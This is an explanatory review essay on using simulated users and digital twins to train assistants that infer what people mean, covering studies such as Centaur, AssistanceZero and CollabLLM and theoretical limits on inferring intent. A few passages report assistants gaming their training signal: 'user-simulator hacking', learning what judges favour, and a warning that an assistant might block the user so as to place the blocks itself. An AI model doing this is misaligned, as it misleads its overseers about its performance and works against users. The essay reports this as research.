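Normalised scores make simulations sound better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer, which ignores individual differences, already scores 75%. Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics adds about one point of raw accuracy, while the interview and survey answers recover two thirds of the 20 points between the most common answer and the ceiling. Some of that gain comes from looking up answers, since the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they contained evidence the model could use to infer it.

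Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. The error was 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone, 0.27 when predicting from demographics, and 0.29 when predicting from the interview and survey together. So a two-hour interview about someone's life helped the model predict their opinions but not their choices with money. This is worrying for anyone who wants to learn intent this way, because a user who asks a robot to tidy a desk also has something to lose.

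### Digital twins

A "digital twin", in this research, is a language model that answers as one particular person, using that person's earlier answers. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for building 2,058 of them. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours answering about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. The researchers held back the answers to a set of classic psychology experiments and a pricing study, and used the twins to predict them. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for the participants when they answered the same questions again and 59.2% for random answers. Random answers score this high because the measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical scales. Normalised by dividing by the participants' retest score, the twins' score is 88% and the score for random answers is 72%.

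Many of those experiments are famous, so the model may have seen them in training. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave the same twins and the original participants identical questions from 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. On a similar measure of closeness, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographics, 0.734 for a model given no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers therefore made almost no difference to how closely the twins matched the participants.

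They did help the twins put people in the right order. The correlation across participants between a twin's answer and its human's averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins built from demographics alone. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

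A correlation of 0.20 is weak, perhaps partly because the questions were hard to predict from the data. The researchers trained a conventional prediction program on the same background data plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. They also tried other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, without much improvement.

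Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests on their own simulations, with more encouraging results. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation, given no personal data, on 64%. Peng's twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they simulated. The two studies used different models, data and questions, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. Personal data plausibly help when the new questions resemble the old ones, as survey questions about religion or politics resemble an interview about someone's life. If so, they may help less with a user's next request, which may not resemble anything in the data about that user.

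### Centaur and the effect of post-training

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model of how people in general behave in psychology experiments. Its developers further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They scored Centaur by the probability it gave to each choice a participant made, and compared it with cognitive models, which are sets of equations that psychologists had written for particular tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data it had not trained on better than these models did, and it also did well on some new tasks.

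This comparison has no retest ceiling. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of how people interpret Centaur's results, points out that some of the tasks also have no correct answers to compare human performance with. In one of them, participants choose repeatedly between options whose chances of paying out keep changing. Centaur's negative log-likelihood on this task is 0.51, which corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It is unclear how much of the remaining 40% anyone could predict.

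Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli et al., 2025) argues that Centaur is a path towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Other critics complained that Centaur could recall far too many digits and produced reaction times no human could match (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*).

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. They took four tasks on which Centaur did especially well and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what the participant saw and did. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four. It also beat them when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when given only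 the participant's sequence of key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

The J test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what the participant did, and nobody told the participant to press J every time, so a good forecaster who saw the record would ignore the instruction too. Centaur also predicted significantly worse without the original instructions, so it does use them to some extent. But the results are still a problem for anyone hoping to learn what users mean from such a model, because a simulated user can be very good at predicting the next key press from the last twenty and still be little help in working out what "tidy my desk" means.

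Centaur's lead developer has since published a much larger comparison, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and used them to compare *base models*, which have only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, with versions that developers have *post-trained* to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. They again measured how much probability each model gave to what people did.

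Post-trained models did worse in almost every direct comparison. The average effect, in standard deviations, was 0.11 for instruction-following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. These effects are below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small, but they have been growing. In successive generations of Qwen, a family of open models, the gap for instruction-following rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Post-trained models may be too decisive, while people are noisy, but that can't fully explain the gap, because a post-trained model's favourite answer also matches people's less often than it did before post-training.

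The choice of model therefore matters. Assistants are the easiest models to use as simulated people, but training a model to be an assistant appears to make it slightly worse at simulating real people. Post-training need not have this effect. Centaur, a post-trained model, predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training set, which is also some evidence that it did more than memorise patterns. But when Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

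Binz and colleagues also gave the models information about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions of that participant's behaviour was close to zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Personal information did not help in the economic games either.

Simulation from brain data is much further from producing a usable simulated person. Centaur's developers tested whether the model's internal states could predict brain activity, using scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Training on human choices improved the correlation by about 0.007 over the original language model. The scans covered the brain's language areas during reading, and the researchers combined them across people, so even a perfect score would not have shown what any of the five wanted. Simulating a person from the brain's wiring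 is harder still. In 2024, researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

### Simulated users in conversation

An AI that learns what users mean will need simulated users who make requests and respond to the results, which is different from filling in a questionnaire. It is also harder to set a ceiling for conversations, because people who repeat a conversation remember how it went the first time.

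*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated customers with real ones in customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, it expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. Real customers were more accusatory and changed strategy less often. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

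Simulated customers made the assistant's job easier because they volunteered all the relevant information at the start and patiently cooperated when it made mistakes. A real user might say only "Please tidy my desk," where a simulated one might add "but leave the receipts in order, because I need them for my tax return." Volunteering this information is an especially serious flaw for learning intent, because the assistant gets little practice at working out what people leave unsaid.

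Other studies have also found a gap between simulated and real users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) put people and simulated users in almost identical conversations and found significant differences in behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks. It reports a large gap in behaviour, including things real users do that the simulators miss and things the simulators invent.

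### The errors they share

Simulated people vary less than real people do. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers were less spread out than those of their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographics had 70% of the real spread, and that adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87%.

Simulated humans are also too coherent. Real people's opinions are only loosely connected. The average correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 among Park's participants, compared with 0.36 among simulations built from demographics and 0.21 among those given interviews and surveys. If this carries over to tidying a desk, a simulated user who sorts receipts will also wash cups and file envelopes, whereas the real user sorted the receipts but left two dirty cups next to them.

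Simulated humans are also often too rational. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to prevent a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it. About 45% of people refused, but only 4.0% of their twins did. 98.8% of the twins also knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Twins sometimes reproduce a human bias that their training data may describe. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly favored the default option in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Testing only with published experiments can therefore make simulations look more human than they are.

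The twins were also agreeable. They were more likely than the people they simulated to think that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. Their answers tracked those people's answers less closely when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. A twin like this would be a poor guide to how annoyed a user will be about the receipts.

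Accuracy also differs between groups. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Richer data may reduce these differences. In Park's study, the gap in survey accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. The gaps by education and income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. Some of the unevenness may come from people rather than models, since the participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups.

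### Why more simulated people do not help

Individual errors might not matter if they cancelled out. Some people would come out too cheerful and others too gloomy, and the average of many would be about right. This works when the errors are independent. If every simulated person has the same bias b on a question, and their answers otherwise vary with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the average of n of them is

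b² + s²/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. For the vaccine question, simulating another million people would give a very precise estimate near 4%, while the real refusal rate is about 45%. Simulated people also vary too little, so the margin of error would look even smaller than it should.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer was biased by 0.352 human standard deviations, averaged over the outcomes. This leaves a squared error of about 0.12 (0.352 squared) that adding more twins can't reduce. The average of n real people has an expected squared error of 1/n in the same units, or 0.01 for a hundred people. So on questions like these, an unlimited number of twins would estimate the average answer about as well as eight real people. (Peng and colleagues round this to ten.)

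The simulated people share errors because one model generates all of them. Any bias it learned in training about vaccines, for example, can affect every character. Using several models can therefore help. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* reports that combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed the gap somewhat. But combining models can only cancel errors that differ between them, and Binz and colleagues found that post-training pushed every model family they tested away from human behaviour.

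Real people's answers can correct a bias directly. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on survey results, without interviews or individual records. On held-out questions from survey series in its training data, its predicted distribution of answers was off by 4.5 percentage points, meaning that 4.5 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the real distribution. A statistical model based on demographics was off by 5.1 points, and simply using the national figure was off by 5.6. On new questions, the specialised model was off by 4.7 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, was off by 3.3.

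These are good results for opinion surveys, where simulations can learn from decades of real answers. Nobody has a comparable archive of what people meant when they asked someone to tidy a desk. A developer could ask a hundred real users about receipts and use their answers to correct the simulated ones, but that correction would not show how wrong the simulations are about a child's drawing.

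## Whether assistants trained on simulated users serve real ones

Simulated users are too cooperative and too alike, but an assistant might still learn something useful from them. Researchers can test this directly by training an assistant with simulated users and then letting real people use it. They have tried this on a small scale, mostly in tasks where they know what the user wants and can check whether the user got it.

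### A cooking game

An early experiment used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, as many times as they can before time runs out.

Game-playing AIs often learn by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, and an AI that has only played with itself is unprepared for human mistakes. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues therefore trained some AI players of a cooking game with other AIs and one with a learned model of human play. The human model was a small neural network trained to imitate recordings of people, with only about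 sixteen two-player games for each kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues first tested the AI cooks with a second human model, trained on recordings they had held back. The cook that had trained with a human model did far better than the others. They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one kind of AI cook in five kitchens. The human-trained cook was better in three kitchens and about as good as the best of the others in the remaining two, so its advantage was smaller with real people. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people adapt to an inflexible partner, which their simulated human could not do. For example, the self-trained cooks stuck to one route to the serving hatch, and people learned to keep out of the way.

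It is also possible that the human model helped because it was erratic, and that any sufficiently varied set of partners would have done as well. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the idea some support. In that study, 25 people played in one of the kitchens with four AI cooks. Only the cook trained to handle diverse conventions, such as which way to walk around the kitchen, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human.

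Everyone in these experiments had the same goal of making onion soup, and the game scored them by the number of bowls, so none of the AI cooks had to work out what the person wanted. The experiments tested whether a simulated human can teach an AI to anticipate what people do, which is only part of learning what they mean.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the assistant has to work out the user's goal. The user has the plan of a house to build in the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant can see what the user builds and can place and remove blocks itself, but it can't see the plan.

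This is an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal θ known only to the human. Earlier experiments had around ten possible goals or fewer. Here, θ is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each of which may be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1.

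The assistant's neural network takes in the history h of what both players have done. For every space in the grid, it estimates the probability of each kind of block. It also predicts the user's next action. A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, replacing the reward it can't observe with an average over possible plans:

expected reward = Σ P(θ | h) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

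The sum runs over the plans θ, s is the current state of the building, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant. If the network assigns a 70% chance that an empty space should hold a plank, placing one earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40%, placing one loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the user does something that gives more information about the plan. Training improves the network's guesses by comparing them with the true plan.

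Separating the guess from the action mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that has to learn both at once. Most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero also cut the simulated user's actions from 200 to 158. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped PPO, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the user from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

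The simulated users came from recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models of three types. Some played close to optimally, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with planning. The table compares one model of each type with real people. Prediction error is measured on people building alone, and lower is better.

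| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House complete after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal player | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real builders. The models that also planned were slightly worse at predicting the next action, yet they produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with near-optimal players did worst when paired with other simulated users. So a simulator's accuracy on single actions does not reliably predict how well it will train an assistant.

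Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others that resemble commercial products. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other had further training to imitate the experienced human helper. The simulated user needed 245 actions to build alone, about 240 with either of these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers did not fully compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, because people would have had to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

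Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and they did the other four in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They were not told which helper was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero impressed participants by learning from corrections. When a user broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones.

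This is good evidence that an assistant trained with simulated users can help real ones. Recordings of five people were enough to build a simulated user, and an assistant trained with it inferred unfamiliar plans from the behaviour of new people. Sixteen people is a small sample, but each compared all the helpers on the same house, and the program could check the result block by block.

The range of goals is narrower than 10^400 suggests, because all the plans in training and testing came from one collection of player-built houses. Unlike someone tidying a desk, the participants also saw their plan as a transparent overlay, so their goal was complete and fixed before they placed a block.

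### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the same idea to chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the conversation achieved it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had built something similar in *CollabLLM*. They were trying to correct a flaw in ordinary training, which scores each reply on its own. This favours a confident guess over a question, because a question gives the user nothing immediately.

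Their method scores a reply by the conversation it leads to. The assistant proposes a reply, and GPT-4o-mini, playing a user with a goal hidden from the assistant, continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the average over the simulated continuations:

score of reply = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

Task success measures how closely the result matches the hidden goal, such as an existing article or a working program. A language model judges engagement.

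In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. Another reply asks what the user wants. A judge given only the immediate reply preferred the code, but the question scored much higher after the simulation ran for two more turns, because the user's answer led to a correct program.

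Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline, which was the same model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains were modest. The final version of CollabLLM raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 11% to 13% and the share of correct maths answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The engagement score for document writing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but another language model assigned that score.

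CollabLLM also did well with real users. In the user study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model, and they finished 10.4% faster. One user complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

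In the simulations, intent was a hidden document or problem that the researchers could compare with the result. The people in the study chose a topic from a list and had their own rough idea of what to write. Nobody could compare the finished text with that idea, so the study measured approval. An assistant that persuaded someone to accept a different essay would have scored just as well if they liked it.

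Wu and colleagues also tested whether a version trained only on coding would ask for clarification when needed on other tasks. On a reading task, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of unambiguous ones, up from 10%. Some ability to recognize when clarification was needed had transferred from coding, but the model had also become more likely to ask in general.

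### Gains that disappear with people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares two assistants that were trained identically except for the simulated user they practised with, so any difference between them must come from the simulator. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The other was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant could not see, which a language model had extracted from a real conversation.

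The researchers then followed Wu's study design with 283 people and the same three kinds of writing. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The first two rows of the table give scores out of 100 from language-model judges. The last row gives the percentage of comparisons each trained assistant won against the untrained one.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-played user | Trained with user model fine-tuned on real messages |
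|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Real people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-played user gained 20 points with that user, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. Testing it with the other simulator would have revealed only part of the problem, since it still gained 12 points there. Some of those points may have come from learning what the judges favored, because the same kind of judging supplied the reward during training.

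Training with the fine-tuned user model improved the assistant, though a 58.1% win rate is modest. Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-played user more realistic by starting with a real person's message and adding personalities such as an impatient one. On a benchmark made from real conversations, this raised the share of requirements that the trained assistant satisfied from 53.6% to 57.7%, compared with 61.5% for training with the fine-tuned user. Using a larger model for the simulated user helped when that model was fine-tuned, but made no significant difference when it was role-playing. The difference between the two kinds of training was largest in creative writing and insignificant in maths and coding, where success depends less on understanding a particular user.

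The failure fits the earlier evidence that assistants make unrealistic simulated users, which *OdysSim* (2026) and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also report.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a related problem, "user-simulator hacking", in which an assistant can learn phrases that get extra hints or favourable replies from one particular simulator. Its training score then keeps rising while its performance with a different simulator falls. A desk robot might learn that a certain question makes the simulated user list every paper worth keeping, when a real user would answer "just tidy it". *LOGIGEN* recommends using more varied simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one simulated customer to show 13 kinds of behaviour, including withholding information and making requests that company policy forbids.

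It is unclear why Wu's assistant succeeded with people when Suh's role-play-trained assistant did not, since both practised with a prompted language model. The two experiments used different models and rewards. Wu's reward compared the result with a hidden target, which is harder to satisfy with polish alone, whereas Suh's came entirely from language-model judges. Wu's participants also rated a single assistant, while Suh's chose between two. Nobody has yet tested these differences separately.

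### Asking about what the user left out

Training with simulated users has more clearly succeeded in teaching assistants to ask about missing details. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with very detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed 1 to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a request for an image. They gave a simulated user the full description but told it to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of the removed details that its final description included.

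Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6%, about the same as the untrained one, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. When allowed to decide when to stop asking, however, it tended to stop too early.

The researchers then showed photographs to 76 people, who described them to the assistant and answered its questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's questions increased the similarity between the generated image and the photograph by 0.0160, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant's. People also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, 2.8 on average compared with 4.9, and finished sooner, although its questions were longer.

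Training helped much less with real people than with simulated users. Across several comparisons of text and images, it added between 0.014 and 0.034 to the similarity gain with people, and between 0.040 and 0.195 with simulated users. The simulator may not explain the whole gap, because people answered only about three questions, which gave the assistant fewer chances to help.

Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience and stop answering. It did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained with patient ones. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, which the simulation did not predict. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, whereas the simulated users stopped at random.

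*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an experiment with a robot that asks its user which object they mean. The robot completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 of 50 with a real one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulated user's answers averaged 30.2 words and the real user's 4.3. Most of the extra failures with the real user occurred when a short answer fitted several objects. The robot coped well with a large difference in style, but in this test it only had to work out which object the user meant, and a longer answer would often have settled that.

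Simulated people may also be useful for comparing finished assistants. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested four assistants, each working with a real or simulated person who carried out the actions in a simulated environment. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 36% when Gemini 3.1 played the person and from 21% to 43% with three real people. The best and worst assistants were the same in both cases, but the middle two swapped ranks.

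### Goals nobody practised

These experiments suggest that training assistants on simulated users is feasible when the goals are of a familiar kind and developers can check the result. They also suggest that a modest amount of real human data can make a simulated user much more useful for training. We can't infer from them how the same assistants would treat a kind of goal that was missing from both the training and the test.

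For example, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of the game Overcooked with tomatoes as well as onions. One AI cook had trained with partners that made onion soup in many different ways but never made tomato soup. When a human partner started a tomato soup, the AI added onions, producing a mixture that was worth nothing. The paper proposes including partners with other preferences in the training pool. This helps with tomatoes, but someone has to think of those preferences in advance.

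Testing with more people does not solve this if they all have the same kind of goal. Suppose a fraction q of real requests falls outside the range of the test. The assistant's success rate in use is then

(1 − q) × success inside the range + q × success outside it

The test measures the success rate only for requests inside the range. If that rate is 95% and one request in ten is outside the range, the overall rate could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. A larger study would measure the 95% more precisely, but the success rate outside the range would still be unknown. The average could also obscure the most serious mistakes, because it counts every mistake equally and a misunderstanding about a tax return does more harm than a misplaced plank.

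In the Minecraft experiment, an assistant that had learned to help users build what they want could have scored about the same as one that had learned to finish normal-looking houses. The two would behave differently if a user wanted a hole in the roof for a telescope. The second assistant would fill the hole, and nobody would correct it if the user was busy on the other side of the house.

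## Why a sample of answers fits many different intentions

The Minecraft assistant that fills in the telescope hole has learned a rule that fits every house it trained on. A short calculation shows that such rules are extremely common.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a robot describes every piece of paper by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it is old, whether it is handwritten and whether it has figures. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of paper. A rule assigns each kind to "keep" or "throw away", so there are 2^1024 possible rules.

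Developers now ask simulated users about 100 of these kinds and get a clear, honest answer each time. A rule that fits the answers must treat those 100 kinds correctly but can do anything with the other 924, so 2^924 rules, or about 10^278, fit perfectly. Exactly half of these rules throw away any given kind of paper that the developers didn't ask about. A learner that gave every rule the same prior weight would therefore still put the chance that users want that kind thrown away at 50%, as it did before the first answer.

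Real learners generalise because their priors favour some rules over others. For example, a learner might consider only rules that depend on at most two features. This excludes all but 472 of the 2^1024 rules before the learner sees any answers, and a few dozen well-chosen answers would then single one out. But if what users want depends on three features, the right rule is among those excluded, and the learner may adopt a wrong rule that happens to fit the sample.

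On the desk, "discard old papers" and "discard unwanted papers" can agree for a long time.

| Paper | Discard old papers | Discard unwanted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes from last spring | Bin | Bin |
| Expired bus timetable | Bin | Bin |
| Yesterday's receipt | Keep | Keep |
| This morning's letter | Keep | Keep |
| Will from 1998 | Bin | Keep |

Until the will turns up, both rules fit the answers. A prior that favours short programs, like Hibbard's, will probably prefer the wrong rule, the one based on age. A program can often read a paper's age off the page, but to identify unwanted papers it would have to specify everything the user cares about, which would make it far longer.

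One question about an old will would show which rule the user means, but a random sample of papers may not include one. If the rules give different answers for only one paper in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will miss the difference about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). A sample of ten thousand would almost never miss it. Simulated users make ten thousand questions practical to ask, but this helps only if the program that generates the simulated desks sometimes puts an old will on one.

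### When more answers do not help

Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains for several kinds of data. They studied reward functions that score each step of an agent's behaviour, and they call a reward function *partially identifiable* if others would fit infinite data equally well.

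This ambiguity is often harmless. For example, if one reward function gives exactly twice the scores of another, a robot that maximises either will behave the same way. Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data meet this condition when the robot looks for the best behaviour in the environment the data came from.

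One exception is data from people who always choose the better of two outcomes. Their choices reveal the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gaps, so a robot could not tell whether a neater desk is worth a small risk to the receipts. People who sometimes choose the worse outcome reveal more. A common model of their choices is

P(user prefers outcome 2) = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

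where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two outcomes and β measures how reliably the user picks the better one. Suppose a user prefers intact receipts to shredded ones 99% of the time and a straight pile to a crooked one 60% of the time. The gap in reward is then ln(99/1) / ln(60/40), or about 11, times as large for the receipts. This calculation relies on simulated users making mistakes as often as real ones do. If a simulated user chose the straight pile 99% of the time too, straightness would seem as important as the receipts.

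Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the robot moves to a new environment. Suppose the robot can send the receipts to the user's accountant by internal post, which delivers 90% of them in the first office but only 50% in the second.

| | Delivered | Lost | Average in first office | Average in second office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | +2 | −8 | +1 | −3 |
| Learned reward | 0 | +10 | +1 | +5 |

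People's choices in the first office depend only on the average, so they fit both reward functions. In the second office, a robot with the learned reward would be eager to use the post. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data depend only on such averages, then wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, the learned reward can have any average value at all. (The proof assumes that rewards can depend on what follows an action as well as on the action.)

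Simulated users can help here, because developers can ask them directly how bad it would be if the post lost the receipts. In the mathematical model, enough noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward for every possible step in the original environment.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

All of this assumes that developers know how people turn their preferences into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where developers do not know this.

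They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's *policy* π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

A robot that knew a person's whole policy could predict them perfectly, but to help them it would still have to work out which part of the policy comes from their reward function R and which from their planner p. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without assumptions about p, R could be anything, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. They gave three simple explanations that fit every possible policy.

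| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Chooses the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Chooses the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the policy regardless of reward |

Suppose the user sorts the receipts every evening. A robot that accepted the rational explanation would help sort them, and one that accepted the anti-rational explanation would scatter them. If the user were indifferent, it wouldn't matter what the robot did. Even the rational explanation is bad, because it assumes the user never makes mistakes. If the user threw away a warranty along with the old envelopes, the robot would conclude that they wanted to.

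More sensible explanations also have an opposite. Suppose p and R describe a user who wants to keep receipts but occasionally loses one. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

so a user who wants to lose receipts and is bad at it would behave in exactly the same way. Watching the user in more environments can't separate the two explanations, because both already fit what the user would do everywhere.

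Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that if a robot has no information about which reward function is right, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-rational explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

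They argue that any explanation that fits contains enough information to reproduce the policy, since running p on R gives π. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines of code, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does, then choose the highest reward", can turn that program into any of the three explanations. All three are therefore almost as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

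Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is much longer than the three simple ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify how much the digits changed each person's offer.

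Much of that information is not in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. If a sensible explanation needed just 100 bits more than an absurd one, a prior that halved an explanation's weight for each extra bit would make the sensible one about 10^30 times less likely. No data could correct this, because both explanations predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

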